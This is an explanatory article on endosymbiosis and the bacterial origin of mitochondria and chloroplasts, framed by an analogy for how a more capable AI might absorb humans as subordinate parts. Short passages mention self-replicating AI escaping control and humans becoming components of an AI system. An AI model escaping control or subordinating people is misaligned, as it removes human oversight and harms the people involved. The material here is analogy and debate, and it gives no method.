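# Endosymbiosis and the idea that humans could be absorbed by AI rather than destroyed

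## What endosymbiosis is and why it enters arguments about AI

Endosymbiosis is an arrangement in which one organism, the endosymbiont, lives inside the cells or body of another, the host. Single-celled algae live this way inside reef-building corals, as do nitrogen-fixing bacteria in the root nodules of peas and beans. The two most consequential cases began long ago, when free-living bacteria came to live inside other cells and over time lost the ability to live anywhere else. Their descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal, plant and fungal cells, and chloroplasts, which capture sunlight in plant and algal cells. Some writers on artificial intelligence use this history as an analogy for how a more capable system might take humans in as working parts instead of wiping them out.

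### Cells and their organelles

All organisms are made of cells, which come in two basic types. Prokaryotes are typically single-celled and have no nucleus. They include bacteria and archaea, which biologists began to tell apart only in 1977, when molecular comparisons showed how distantly related the two groups are. Eukaryotes have cells with a nucleus, a membrane-bound compartment that holds most of the cell's DNA. They include all animals, plants and fungi, as well as many single-celled organisms such as amoebae. *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level* (2025) dates the emergence of the eukaryotic cell to around 1.5 to 1.8 billion years ago. Most biologists now think the host that acquired the mitochondrion was an archaeon, though they still dispute how the two cells first came together.

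Eukaryotic cells also contain organelles, specialised parts that cannot live on their own. Mitochondria use oxygen to break down food and store the energy in a small molecule, ATP, that the rest of the cell can use. They also help regulate calcium, take part in making amino acids and the building blocks of DNA, and produce heme, the iron compound that lets blood carry oxygen. Only about 15 per cent of the more than 1,000 kinds of protein in a mitochondrion have to do with energy, according to *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* (2025). Chloroplasts, which belong to a family of plant organelles called plastids, use sunlight to turn water and carbon dioxide into sugar, releasing oxygen. They also produce fatty acids, among other things.

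### From Mereschkowsky to Margulis

In 1883 the botanist Andreas Schimper suggested in a footnote that green plants might have originated in the union of a colourless organism with a green one. Constantin Mereschkowsky was the first to argue the point at length. *Annotated English translation of Mereschkowsky's 1905 paper* (Martin and Kowallik, 1999) describes him as a botanist of little standing at a small Russian university. His paper, *Über Natur und Ursprung der Chromatophoren im Pflanzenreiche* (1905), argued that chloroplasts are reduced cyanobacteria, the photosynthetic bacteria then called blue-green algae, and that plants owe their ability to live on light entirely to them. He also wrongly traced the nucleus to an endosymbiont and missed the bacterial origin of mitochondria (Martin, Garg and Zimorski, 2015, *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin*).

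In the 1920s, the American anatomist Ivan Wallin argued that mitochondria descended from bacteria. He believed they could be grown outside the cell. Portier, an earlier French advocate of the theory, had believed this too, but his cultures were very likely contaminating bacteria. Wallin also thought chloroplasts were transformed mitochondria, so neither he nor Mereschkowsky proposed separate bacterial ancestors for the two.

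Accounts differ on how the idea was first received. Martin and Kowallik report that it was very popular among biologists in the first two decades of the twentieth century and lost favour soon after the First World War, while Sato, in *Complex origins of chloroplast membranes with photosynthetic machineries*, finds that Mereschkowsky's version had no impact on biology before 1950. The later scorn is undisputed. In 1925 the cell biologist Edmund Wilson called Mereschkowsky's scheme an "entertaining fantasy", though he added in the same book that Wallin's idea might some day deserve more serious consideration.

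Lynn Margulis, an American biologist who then published under the name Lynn Sagan, brought the idea back. Sagan (1967), in *On the Origin of Mitosing Cells*, proposed that three parts of the eukaryotic cell had once been free-living prokaryotes: mitochondria, chloroplasts, and the basal bodies of flagella, which sit at the base of the whip-like tails that many cells use to swim. About fifteen journals reportedly turned the paper down. She said that the ideas were old, and set out to reconcile them with recent biochemistry and the history of oxygen on Earth. Martin (2017), in *Physiology, anaerobes, and the origin of mitosing cells 50 years on*, credits her with the first thorough theory that derives mitochondria and chloroplasts from two different bacterial endosymbionts. He also counts twenty independent origins of chloroplasts in one of her diagrams, whereas biologists now accept only one.

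Her paper started a debate that ran into the 1980s. Opponents held that organelles had formed from the cell's own material. Gene sequences eventually settled the question, first for chloroplasts. In 1982, Michael Gray and Ford Doolittle still titled their review of the field *Has the endosymbiont hypothesis been proven?* In 2017, Martin described the bacterial origin of mitochondria and chloroplasts as uncontested textbook knowledge.

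### The evidence for bacterial ancestry

Textbooks usually list five kinds of evidence for endosymbiosis, which vary greatly in strength. The best known is that mitochondria and chloroplasts contain their own DNA, separate from the DNA in the nucleus. Researchers detected it in the early 1960s, and it did much to revive the theory, because a descendant of a free-living bacterium should have genes. But people who thought organelles arose within the cell could explain the DNA too. In 1975, Lawrence Bogorad suggested that the genome of a single ancestral cell had split into clusters and that a membrane had formed around each one, which would also leave DNA inside organelles. The DNA is therefore suggestive but not conclusive, and its main value was that it gave biologists sequences to compare.

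Organelles also have their own ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. Martin and colleagues point out that a eukaryotic cell usually has archaeal-type ribosomes in its main body and bacterial-type ribosomes in its mitochondria. Plants have a third set, also bacterial, in their chloroplasts. A merger would produce this mixture. But in *The Philosophical Approach*, an interview with Gitschier, Doolittle recalls that when he began, the dominant view was that bacteria had evolved into blue-green algae, and blue-green algae into all eukaryotes. On that view, a chloroplast might resemble blue-green algae because the whole cell descended from them and the chloroplast had changed least. Bacterial-type ribosomes are strong evidence of a merger, but they could not rule out this explanation until someone compared their sequences.

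Division is weaker evidence of a bacterial origin. Chloroplasts and mitochondria multiply by splitting in two, as bacteria do, and Schimper saw that if a plant cell never makes a chloroplast from scratch, the relationship begins to look like a symbiosis. But a part that first arose inside the cell could also be passed down by splitting. Margulis inferred a bacterial ancestor for the basal bodies of flagella on partly similar grounds, since she treated them as self-reproducing, but that inference failed.

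The double membrane around each organelle also suggests a bacterial origin, because a bacterium that entered another cell would bring its own membrane and might gain another from the host. The inner membrane of the mitochondrion contains cardiolipin, a fatty molecule also found in prokaryotic membranes. But Rudolf Raff and Henry Mahler, who opposed the theory in 1972, proposed that the respiratory membrane of a large ancestral cell had folded inwards and pinched off closed vesicles, which later acquired an outer membrane.

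Researchers told the theories apart by working out the family tree. Ribosomal RNA, which forms the core of the ribosome, occurs in every cell and changes slowly, so the number of differences between two versions is a measure of how long ago the two lineages shared an ancestor. Linda Bonen, who had worked as a technician for the microbiologist Carl Woese, brought an early method of comparison to Halifax, where Doolittle had his laboratory. Researchers fed a culture radioactive phosphorus, isolated its RNA, cut the RNA into fragments with enzymes and spread them out in a pattern of spots. They used the spots to compile a catalogue of short sequences, which they could compare with another organism's.

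The decisive evidence is the ancestry of organelle genes, because the two theories led to different expectations about it. If a cell had made its organelles from its own substance, the organelles' genes should have their closest relatives in that cell's nucleus. If the organelles came from outside, their genes' closest relatives should be in free-living bacteria. Bonen and Doolittle found bacterial relatives for chloroplasts in 1975, and Robert Schwartz and Margaret Dayhoff found them for mitochondria in 1978. Schwartz and Dayhoff's trees placed chloroplasts among the cyanobacteria and mitochondria among oxygen-respiring bacteria. Martin stresses that the competing explanations of organelle DNA had not predicted this result, and he judges that it eventually quieted the critics.

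The bacterial origin of mitochondria took longer to establish than that of chloroplasts. Gray (2017), in *Lynn Margulis and the endosymbiont hypothesis*, explains that this was because mitochondria are older, generally retain fewer genes, and have genetic systems that vary so much between species that in 1981 Mahler could still describe them as unlike those of both prokaryotes and eukaryotes. The team that sequenced human mitochondrial DNA thought the endosymbiont might have been no closer to living prokaryotes than to eukaryotes. Two later findings removed most of the doubt. The ribosomal RNA of plant mitochondria, which evolves unusually slowly, pointed to an origin in one class of bacteria, the alphaproteobacteria. And the jakobids, a group of single-celled eukaryotes, were found to have gene-rich mitochondrial DNA that strongly resembles a shrunken bacterial genome.

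The third part of Margulis's proposal failed the same test. She had predicted that flagella would have their own DNA. A 1989 report seemed to confirm this, but others could not reproduce the result, and nobody has found a flagellar genome since. This does not strictly refute the claim, because some highly reduced relatives of mitochondria have also lost all their DNA. But only a resemblance in shape supports it, and other biologists gave it up, though Margulis did not.

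Biologists have not agreed on which living bacteria are the closest relatives of mitochondria or chloroplasts. Most of the proteins in today's mitochondria and chloroplasts do not appear to come from the original endosymbiont, so Gray calls both organelles mosaics. Sato goes further and doubts that one endosymbiotic event can explain the chloroplast's membranes. He complains that biologists stopped checking the theory once they had accepted it. His objection concerns how much of the chloroplast came from the bacterium, and does not affect the placing of the chloroplast's own genes among cyanobacteria. For mitochondria, the newest test favours the standard account. Some researchers had proposed that the Metamonada, a group of microbes with much-reduced mitochondria, got theirs from a separate bacterium. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria*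 (2026) reports a search through 1,399 proteins inferred for the group's ancestor. The search found a few protein families of alphaproteobacterial origin, all absent from the one subgroup that has lost the organelle entirely. That pattern fits a single acquisition, although the number of families is small.

### Individuals, incumbents and the merger model

The event matters beyond cell biology because it changed what counts as one organism. An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so natural selection acts on it as a whole. A free-living bacterium is an example because it divides, its descendants inherit its traits with slight mutations, and those that divide faster become more common. In a transition in individuality, formerly independent individuals become parts of a new evolutionary individual. Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist, gives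 the evolution of multicellular organisms from single-celled ancestors as an example. A skin cell in an animal still divides, but its line ends when the animal dies, and selection acts mainly on whole animals. His other example is the eukaryotic cell, in which two lineages that had reproduced separately came to reproduce as one.

An incumbent is an established population that faces a newcomer with greater or different abilities. It can go extinct, as New Zealand's giant flightless birds, the moa, did within a few centuries of people arriving. It can decline but survive in a smaller range, as the red squirrel has in Britain since the introduction of the American grey. It can coexist with the newcomer, as bacteria and archaea have with eukaryotes for well over a billion years. Or it can be absorbed and persist inside something else. These fates can overlap. The Neanderthals vanished as a population,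 but most people alive today carry a little of their DNA, which is a much more limited form of absorption than the one that produced mitochondria.

Sagan put several of these outcomes into a single story of early life. In her account, photosynthetic cells replaced older ones that drew their energy directly from ultraviolet light. The oxygen they released forced other cells to adapt or retreat to places without it, and one oxygen-avoiding cell took in an oxygen-breathing bacterium that became the mitochondrion. The chronology has since changed. By Martin's dates, the oceans lacked oxygen until about 580 million years ago, some billion years after eukaryotes arose, so the rise of oxygen was much less sudden than she supposed. Her story still shows how one upheaval can affect existing organisms in different ways.

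People who argue about AI turn to such cases because humans have never shared the world for long with machines that surpass them in every area, so there is no record of how often that ends well. Older encounters between established populations and abler newcomers are the nearest substitute, and their mechanisms and outcomes are known. But people's conclusions depend heavily on which case they choose. Someone who starts from the moa will expect extinction, while someone who starts from bacteria will expect humans to go on more or less as before. Rainey draws on more than one case, comparing self-replicating AI that escapes control to viruses and invasive organisms, then turning to the origin of the eukaryotic cell for a different possibility.

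That possibility is the merger model. In its plainest form, an incumbent may become a component of a larger whole instead of being displaced or left alone. For humans and AI, this would mean that people continue to exist, but as parts of a system that persists and spreads as one unit. The model leaves open how likely this is and whether anyone should want it.

The model also leaves open which part humans would play. The eukaryotic cell formed when an archaeon merged with a bacterium living inside it, and both lost their separate existence. Rainey worries that humans would be the subordinate partner, like the mitochondrion in a cell. A person who hears that humans might "merge" with AI may instead picture humans as the host and the machines as a useful new organelle.

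## How a bacterium came to live inside another cell

The merger model is based on an event in which an archaeon and a bacterium became one cell. Biologists agree that this happened but disagree about how it started. The two cells may have traded waste products, the archaeon may have swallowed the bacterium and failed to digest it, or the bacterium may have invaded the archaeon. Biologists also disagree about whether the archaeon was already a complex cell or a small, simple one much like the bacterium.

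### The two partners

The host most likely came from the Asgard archaea, a group discovered in 2015, when researchers sequenced DNA from deep-sea sediment, sorted the fragments into genomes and found archaea carrying genes previously known only in eukaryotes. Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira (2026), in *Asgard archaea*, report hundreds of such genes and describe the group as the closest known prokaryotic relatives of eukaryotes. Many of the genes resemble those that eukaryotes use to build an internal skeleton or move material in small membrane sacs.

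The archaeon also seems to have supplied most of the later cell's basic machinery. In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026) traced the origins of the core genes of the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes. They found that Asgard archaea were the largest contributor to most of the conserved systems. Alphaproteobacteria, the class to which biologists trace mitochondria, made a limited contribution, mainly to energy conversion.

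Researchers still dispute where eukaryotes branch off within the Asgard archaea, and the answer depends heavily on how they treat the data. Over two billion years, many positions in a protein change more than once, which erases part of the record. Organisms that live in heat also tend to have proteins of similar composition, so distant relatives can look close. In *Inference and reconstruction of the heimdallarchaeial ancestry of eukaryotes*, Eme, Tamarit and colleagues (2023) assembled 63 new Asgard genomes from eleven sites and compared proteins that archaea share with eukaryotes. In the untreated data, eukaryotes grouped with a heat-loving order, the Njordarchaeales, and this grouping recurred in 99 per cent of resampled versions of the data. To deal with both problems, the team then sorted the twenty amino acids into four classes and removed the fastest-changing positions. Eukaryotes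 now grouped with the order Hodarchaeales, within the class Heimdallarchaeia. In *Author Correction*, Eme, Tamarit and colleagues (2026) reported that three of their 57 proteins were partly redundant, and that the other 54 gave the same placement.

In 2025, *Deep origin of eukaryotes outside Heimdallarchaeia within Asgardarchaeota* added 223 nearly complete genomes and found instead that the eukaryotic lineage split off before the sampled Heimdallarchaeia diversified. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, also place eukaryotes beside the Heimdallarchaeia, not among them. *Extensive lateral gene transfer between proto‐eukaryotes and Heimdallarchaeia suggests their close association* examines the trees one gene at a time. In the larger of its two species samples, the closest relatives of eukaryotes were Asgard archaea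 in 50 of the clear cases and other archaea in 27. These counts change with the choice of genes and species, and they support an Asgard host better than they support any particular Asgard branch as the host.

The host's branch matters because living relatives are the best guide to what the host could do. *Metagenomic insights into Heimdallarchaeia clades from the deep-sea cold seep* describes genomic evidence that Heimdallarchaeia could live without oxygen, but also in sunlit water with a little oxygen, which they could use for respiration. A host from within that class might have coped with oxygen before it met the bacterium, but it might not have if its lineage split off earlier.

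The bacterium's place in the evolutionary tree is no better settled. *On the origin of mitochondria* describes three competing placements. Many studies put mitochondria beside the Rickettsiales, an order of alphaproteobacteria that live inside other cells and include the bacterium that causes typhus. Others put them beside a free-living group, and since 2018 some have placed them outside all known alphaproteobacteria. Mitochondrial DNA is rich in the letters A and T, and mitochondrial proteins evolve at unusual speeds. These features can make mitochondria appear near fast-evolving bacteria in a tree even if the two are not closely related. Kay and colleagues' tree agrees with the most recent placement, in which mitochondria are a sister group to nearly all known alphaproteobacteria.

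Biologists also want to know whether the bacterium used oxygen. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* reconstructs the proteins in the mitochondria of the last common ancestor of eukaryotes. Most of the protein families with prokaryotic origins are typical of oxygen-using microbes, but about 15 per cent, including an enzyme that makes hydrogen, are more common in microbes that live without oxygen. These anaerobic proteins occur in many groups of prokaryotes, so they did not necessarily come from the bacterium.

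### Hydrogen, oxygen and the first exchange

In 1998, William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed the hydrogen hypothesis, in which the host was an archaeon that lived on hydrogen and its partner was a bacterium that released hydrogen as waste when it broke down food without oxygen. Closer contact gave the archaeon more hydrogen, so natural selection favoured archaea that wrapped themselves further round their partners. A fully enclosed bacterium could no longer reach its own food, so the arrangement could last only once the host was able to bring food in for it. At first the bacterium gained less than the host, though removing hydrogen can make this kind of fermentation yield more energy.

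The hypothesis also explains mitochondria that do not use oxygen. Some eukaryotes in oxygen-free places have hydrogenosomes, organelles that share an ancestor with mitochondria and make hydrogen. Martin and colleagues point out that Margulis's theory does not account for them, because it assumes the partnership became established through the benefit of using oxygen. The hypothesis also predicts that the host depended on hydrogen. Sousa, Neukirchen and colleagues (2016), in *Lokiarchaeon is hydrogen dependent*, found support for this in the genome of an Asgard archaeon, although nobody had yet grown one.

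Imachi, Nobu and colleagues (2020), in *Isolation of an archaeon at the prokaryote–eukaryote interface*, were the first to grow an Asgard archaeon in the laboratory. They started with a sediment core that a submersible had collected 2,533 metres below the sea surface off Japan. They kept the sediment in a methane-fed bioreactor for more than 2,000 days, then transferred samples through a long series of cultures. After twelve years, they had the archaeon, which they named *Prometheoarchaeum syntrophicum*, growing with just one other microbe. Its cells are about 550 nanometres across and take 14 to 25 days to double in number. They have no visible internal compartments, but they grow long protrusions that often branch.

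The archaeon feeds on amino acids and gives off hydrogen and formate, a simple carbon compound. A partner has to consume both, because high concentrations of either one stop the archaeon's growth completely. Biologists call this kind of partnership, in which one microbe depends on another to use up its waste, syntrophy. The formal description, *Promethearchaeum syntrophicum gen. nov., sp. nov*, which shortened the name slightly, confirms that the archaeon cannot grow without such a partner. The hydrogen hypothesis requires a host that consumes hydrogen, whereas this archaeon produces it. This counts against the hypothesis, but one living species, separated from the host by some two billion years, cannot refute it. Eme and colleagues infer that the common ancestor of the Asgard archaea probably drew its energy from inorganic chemicals, and that the lineage leading to eukaryotes later acquired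 genes for living on organic food. On that reconstruction, a hydrogen-using ancestor is possible, but it may have lived long before the merger.

Imachi and colleagues proposed the entangle-engulf-endogenize model based on their archaeon. It starts with a host that breaks down amino acids in oxygen-free sediment, near bacteria that consume its hydrogen. As oxygen spreads into shallow seas, the host benefits from living next to another bacterium that uses oxygen up, because oxygen poisons some of the host's enzymes. The host's protrusions tangle around this bacterium and eventually enclose it. At the same time, they may wrap the host's DNA in a membrane, forming a primitive nucleus. The enclosed bacterium receives partly digested amino acids from the host and continues to remove oxygen. The host also uses some of the amino acids and vitamin-like compounds that leak from the bacterium or escape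 when it dies. Later the host loses its own energy-yielding reactions and relies on the bacterium's.

At first, then, the host gained protection from oxygen and the bacterium gained food. Mitochondria now supply the host with energy by exporting ATP through a carrier protein that swaps it for spent ADP, and Imachi and colleagues think this carrier evolved in a separate, later step. *Division of labour in a matrix, rather than phagocytosis or endosymbiosis* also discusses protection from oxygen as the bacterium's original service, but proposes a different setting, in which neither cell has to swallow the other. The partners live together in a biofilm, a layer of microbes held in a shared slime, and some of them begin to release spare ATP into it.

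If the host was an archaeon, the cell must have replaced its membrane at some point, because archaea usually build their membranes from different lipids from those of bacteria and eukaryotes. Imachi and colleagues cite evidence that the two kinds of lipid can mix without the membrane failing. Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira add that some archaea, including some Asgards, have the genes to make the bacterial kind. The syntrophy hypothesis of Purificación López-García and David Moreira avoids the need for this change by adding a third partner. In their account, the outer cell was a different bacterium, the archaeon lived inside it as an endosymbiont and became the nucleus, and the ancestor of the mitochondrion arrived later.

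### Captured prey or invading parasite

In another family of accounts, the host was a predator. Amoebae and white blood cells eat by phagocytosis, in which a cell extends its surface around a particle, encloses it in a compartment and digests it there. An archaeon that fed this way might have swallowed a bacterium and failed to digest it. The bacterium would have gained nothing from being caught, but surviving inside the host would have given it shelter and access to the host's food.

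Asgard archaea have some of the right genes for engulfing other cells, such as relatives of the genes that shape the cell surface in eukaryotes, but no cultured Asgard archaeon is known to eat other cells. *Prometheoarchaeum* is small even for a prokaryote, and Imachi and colleagues doubt that such a cell would have the machinery or energy for phagocytosis. *Peculiar morphology of Asgard archaeal cells close to the prokaryote-eukaryote boundary* summarises earlier microscopy of two related species, which showed an internal skeleton of actin, the protein that also supports the surface of eukaryotic cells, but no eukaryote-like compartments. *Phagocytosis-like cell engulfment by a planctomycete bacterium* describes a bacterium that engulfs other cells. This gives the predator account some support, because it suggests that a prokaryote can evolve something like phagocytosis. But the bacterium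 is not a close relative of the host, so it cannot show that the host did the same.

In the invasion account, the bacterium actively entered the host cell. The idea is appealing mainly because many Rickettsiales, an order of bacteria, enter the cells of animals and other eukaryotes. Some of them carry a protein that takes ATP from the host and gives back ADP, the reverse of what mitochondria do. If the ancestor of mitochondria lived like this, it at first gained both food and energy while the host gained nothing. The host benefited only after the bacterium began supplying ATP instead of taking it.

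This account depends on two uncertain steps. The placement of mitochondria beside the Rickettsiales may be an artefact of fast evolution, as the competing trees suggest. Even if it is right, today's Rickettsiales live in eukaryotic cells, which already had mitochondria when these parasites evolved to exploit them. Their ability to invade cells may have evolved after the two lineages separated, in which case it is little evidence about the common ancestor. However, an invader would not have needed a host that could engulf other cells, so the account is compatible with the host being a small, simple archaeon.

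### Was the host already complex?

Kay and colleagues sort the accounts by when the bacterium arrived. In early-mitochondrion accounts such as the hydrogen hypothesis, two simple cells merged, and the nucleus and internal membranes evolved afterwards. In late-mitochondrion accounts such as capture by a predator, the host already had most of these features. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* gives the argument for an early date, which is that most of the new structures make sense as responses to a bacterium living permanently inside an archaeon. The internal membranes, for example, might have grown from sacs that the bacterium shed.

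No living species preserves the intermediate stages, so researchers have looked for evidence in genes. In 2016, Alexandros Pittis and Toni Gabaldón compared the branches of gene family trees that connect eukaryotic genes to their nearest prokaryotic relatives. A longer branch should mean an earlier acquisition. Because some genes evolve faster than others, the two divided each branch's length by the rate at which that gene changed within eukaryotes. Genes from alphaproteobacteria tended to have shorter branches than genes from archaea or other bacteria. Pittis and Gabaldón concluded that the mitochondrion arrived late, in a host that already contained genes of mixed origin.

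In 2021, Julian Vosseberg and colleagues applied a similar measure to gene duplications. New cell parts often evolve when a gene is copied and the copies take on different jobs. If all the main groups of eukaryotes have both copies, the duplication happened before their last common ancestor. Vosseberg and colleagues found that genes for the internal skeleton and for membrane traffic were among the first to duplicate, while most other families expanded after the mitochondrion arrived. In their account, the host already had some eukaryote-like features and became far more complex after the merger. Both studies give the order of events but not their dates, and both assume that genes that evolved faster after the last common ancestor also evolved faster before it.

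Kay and colleagues estimated dates using a relaxed molecular clock, which converts differences between sequences into time while allowing the rate of change to vary between lineages. They built a dated tree of life from 62 genes and 18 fossil calibrations. Eukaryotes appear in this tree more than once because some of their genes descend from the archaeon and others from the bacterium. A split between two groups of eukaryotes must have the same age wherever it appears, so the team could use each fossil date in several places. They then used the dated tree to calibrate 135 individual gene trees, 95 for families of archaeal origin and 40 for families of bacterial origin.

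| Event | Estimated date (billion years ago) |
|---|---|
| Host lineage separates from its closest known archaeal relatives | 3.05–2.79 |
| Duplication that produced ARP3, a protein needed for branched actin | 2.90–2.47 |
| Mitochondrial lineage separates from its closest known bacterial relatives | 2.37–2.13 |
| Endosymbiosis under way | about 2.2 |
| Last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 |

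Kay and colleagues could not date the merger directly, because it leaves no branching point in the evolutionary tree. Instead they estimated when genes from the bacterium began to duplicate, since eukaryotes keep duplicate genes much more often than prokaryotes do. Genes for importing proteins into the mitochondrion were among the earliest to duplicate. The team estimates that 85 per cent of the duplications in genes of archaeal origin had already happened by then. They conclude that the host had an internal skeleton, internal membranes and at least the beginnings of a nucleus before the bacterium arrived, though they do not claim that it was as large or complex as a modern eukaryotic cell.

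The dates do not show how the bacterium got in. Phagocytosis needs branched actin, which could have existed in time, but it also needs digestive compartments. The genes for these compartments began to duplicate at about the same time as the first genes from the bacterium, and the method cannot show which came first. The estimates also place the merger close to the Great Oxidation Event, when oxygen rose in the atmosphere between 2.43 and 2.22 billion years ago. Since most of the ocean stayed almost free of oxygen for more than a billion years afterwards, Kay and colleagues consider a syntrophic exchange plausible.

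A duplication date also gives only a maximum age for the copies' current functions. A gene for the nucleus may have duplicated long before the nucleus existed. The team built its dated tree first and used it to constrain the gene trees, so the younger age of the bacterial lineage favours younger dates for bacterial genes. They acknowledge this and report that their conclusion held after large changes to the tree. They also left out genes that are new to eukaryotes, because the method cannot date them reliably. *Reconstructing the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes* notes that biologists still lack a full account of that ancestor's genes and cannot rigorously test theories of its origin without one.

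Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that the molecular clock may have run fast. A bacterium that respired inside an archaeon would have released reactive oxygen molecules, which damage DNA. Even by the low estimate he cites, mitochondria turn one in every 500 oxygen molecules they consume into reactive ones. The bacterium had evolved alongside oxygen, but Speijer thinks the archaeon had not, so the archaeon's genes would have mutated quickly. Selection would also have favoured any change that repaired or compensated for the damage. This short burst of rapid change would look like a long period of slow change, making the archaeal duplications seem older than they are.

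As evidence, he notes that the mitochondrion's machinery gained about 75 new protein parts after the merger, initially just to stabilise components that mutation had weakened. He also argues that if complex hosts that never acquired a bacterium had existed for hundreds of millions of years, some should have left descendants, yet every known eukaryote has mitochondria or had ancestors with them.

The missing descendants are a gap in the evidence, but a weak argument by themselves, because most ancient lineages have died out. *Breath-giving cooperation*, a 2017 review, makes the same point about an earlier search for eukaryotes that had never had mitochondria. It adds that nobody has found a bacterium living inside an archaeon in an obligatory partnership, so the opposing theory also lacks a known example. The oxygen argument is harder to dismiss, because Kay and colleagues concede that the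 true variation in rates was probably more complicated than any current method can capture. But it assumes a host unused to oxygen, which is uncertain if the host was related to oxygen-respiring Heimdallarchaeia. Speijer also accepts that the relative order of the duplications may be correct, and says that a large majority of researchers favour a complex host. For now the evidence leans towards a host with some internal complexity, but nobody has found an archaeon with a nucleus that could swallow prey, which would settle the matter.

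### Did complexity depend on the mitochondrion's energy?

Nick Lane and William Martin argued in 2010 that a cell cannot become complex without mitochondria, which would make a complex host harder to accept. Bacteria and archaea make most of their ATP across the membrane that surrounds the cell, and this becomes a problem as they grow. If a spherical cell becomes ten times wider, its surface area increases a hundredfold and its volume a thousandfold, leaving each unit of volume with a tenth as much energy-making membrane.

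A large prokaryote could get more energy by folding more membrane into the cell, but Lane and Martin argued that respiratory membranes need genes close by to control them. The cell would have to keep many copies of its whole genome near its membranes, and copying and using all that DNA would use up the extra energy. Mitochondria have abundant membrane and only a small genome of their own. Lane and Martin estimated that this arrangement allowed a 200,000-fold increase in the number of genes a cell could express. If they are right, a complex cell could not have evolved before the merger.

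Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov dispute Lane and Martin's comparison of energy per gene, which is bound to be high in a large cell because the whole cell's energy is divided among its genes. They instead compared the energy that cells of different sizes need. In 2015 they estimated that the energy needed to build a cell rises with its volume to the power of 0.97, almost in direct proportion, with bacteria and eukaryotes on the same line. Copying one extra gene takes no more energy in a larger cell, so it uses a smaller share of that cell's energy, with or without mitochondria. In *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, Lynch and Marinov (2017) conclude that eukaryotes are no more energy-efficient than prokaryotes. They accept that the origin of the mitochondrion was a key event, but see no reason to think that moving energy production inside the cell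 caused the rise of complexity. After critics challenged their data, Lynch and Marinov (2018) replied in *Response to Martin and colleagues* that they had already dealt with the objection and that their conclusions had not changed.

These results show that large cells do not get more energy for their size, but not that a prokaryote could grow large without running short of membrane. Paul Schavemaker and Sergio Muñoz-Gómez calculated that limit in 2022 and found that prokaryotes of up to about 1,000 cubic micrometres need not run out of membrane for respiration. A sphere of that volume is about 12 micrometres wide and more than ten thousand times the volume of a *Prometheoarchaeum* cell. They also found that the eukaryotic way of arranging genes gives only a slight energy advantage for genomes of one to ten million DNA letters, a range they think could include the first eukaryotes. Larger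 and faster-dividing cells would be limited by both membrane and the prokaryotic way of arranging genes, so they argue that eukaryotes could have started without mitochondria but needed them to diversify.

Their calculation narrows Lane and Martin's claim to the idea that mitochondria made large and fast-growing complex cells possible. It also shows that cells could have had enough energy to become complex before the merger, though not that they did. The later gain in energy also cannot explain why the partnership began. *Breath-giving cooperation* points out that the first endosymbionts would have provided little energy, because the host could not use their ATP until a way of exporting it had evolved.

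### Bargain, capture or infection

Biologists broadly agree on who the partners were, but not on what brought them together. The idea that they began by trading waste products has the best support from living organisms. The cultured Asgard archaea depend on other microbes, and Imachi and colleagues find signs of the same dependence across the group, so the host probably lived in close contact with bacteria before it enclosed one. But *Prometheoarchaeum*, one of the cultured archaea, keeps its partners outside, and it continued to grow when Imachi and colleagues replaced its usual companion with a different hydrogen-using microbe. Trading waste could therefore explain how the two cells came to live side by side, but not why one particular bacterium ended up inside and stayed.

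Capture fits the evidence for a complex host, and Kay and colleagues think the most likely host was an archaeon that could take material in through its surface. Capture doesn't explain how prey became a partner, a difficulty that Speijer also raises. Infection has the least direct support, because it relies on a disputed relationship with bacteria that now invade kinds of cell that evolved much later. The three explanations also overlap. A host could have traded with nearby bacteria for a long time and then swallowed one, or a bacterium could have exploited its host before becoming useful to it.

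## How the bacterium lost its genes and its independence

However the bacterium got inside the archaeon, it arrived with enough genes to live on its own. Free-living alphaproteobacteria today range from a very small ocean species with about 1,300 genes to some soil bacteria with more than 8,000. Human mitochondrial DNA is a ring of 16,569 letters with only 37 genes. Thirteen encode proteins, and the other 24 encode the RNA needed to build those proteins. Yet human mitochondria contain about 1,100 kinds of protein, so genes in the nucleus must encode nearly all of them.

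Chloroplast genomes have shrunk in the same way. *Patterns of Genomic Integration of Nuclear Chloroplast DNA Fragments in Plant Species* puts them at about 150,000 letters and roughly 100 protein-coding genes, compared with about seven million letters and more than 5,000 such genes in cyanobacteria. More than 95 per cent of the roughly 3,000 kinds of protein in chloroplasts come from nuclear genes, according to *Transfer of chloroplast rbcL and atpB genes to nucleus enables partial rescue*.

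These figures do not show how many genes moved from the bacterium to the nucleus, because the bacterium lost many genes entirely and many of the nuclear genes that now serve mitochondria did not come from it.

### Genes that became redundant

A free-living bacterium needs genes for finding food, building a cell wall and surviving heat or drought. Inside the archaeon, it had a steadier environment and probably some ready-made nutrients. If the host supplied an amino acid that the bacterium could also make, a mutation that broke the bacterium's gene for it would do no harm, so natural selection would not remove the mutation. Further mutations would damage the gene beyond repair, and its remains would eventually disappear because bacteria tend to lose unused DNA. Bacteria that live permanently inside insects have also lost many of their genes.

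Each such loss made it harder for the bacterium to leave, since it could no longer make something it would need outside. But an organelle still needs many of the proteins that its ancestor made for itself. It could lose the genes for those proteins only if copies elsewhere supplied them instead.

### How DNA escapes to the nucleus

Mitochondria and chloroplasts sometimes break open and spill their DNA into the cell. Some fragments reach the nucleus, where they can end up in a chromosome when the cell repairs a break in it. One repair method joins loose DNA ends whether or not they belong together, so it sometimes inserts stray pieces.

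In 2003, Huang, Ayliffe and Timmis measured how often genes move from the chloroplast to the nucleus in tobacco. They put a gene for resistance to the antibiotic kanamycin, designed to work only in the nucleus, into tobacco chloroplasts. They then used pollen from these plants to fertilise ordinary tobacco. Tobacco seedlings normally inherit their chloroplasts from the mother, so a seedling could resist kanamycin only if the gene had reached the nucleus on the father's side. In about 250,000 seedlings, they found 16 independent cases, or one transfer for every 16,000 or so pollen grains. The resistant plants passed the gene on the way plants pass on nuclear genes.

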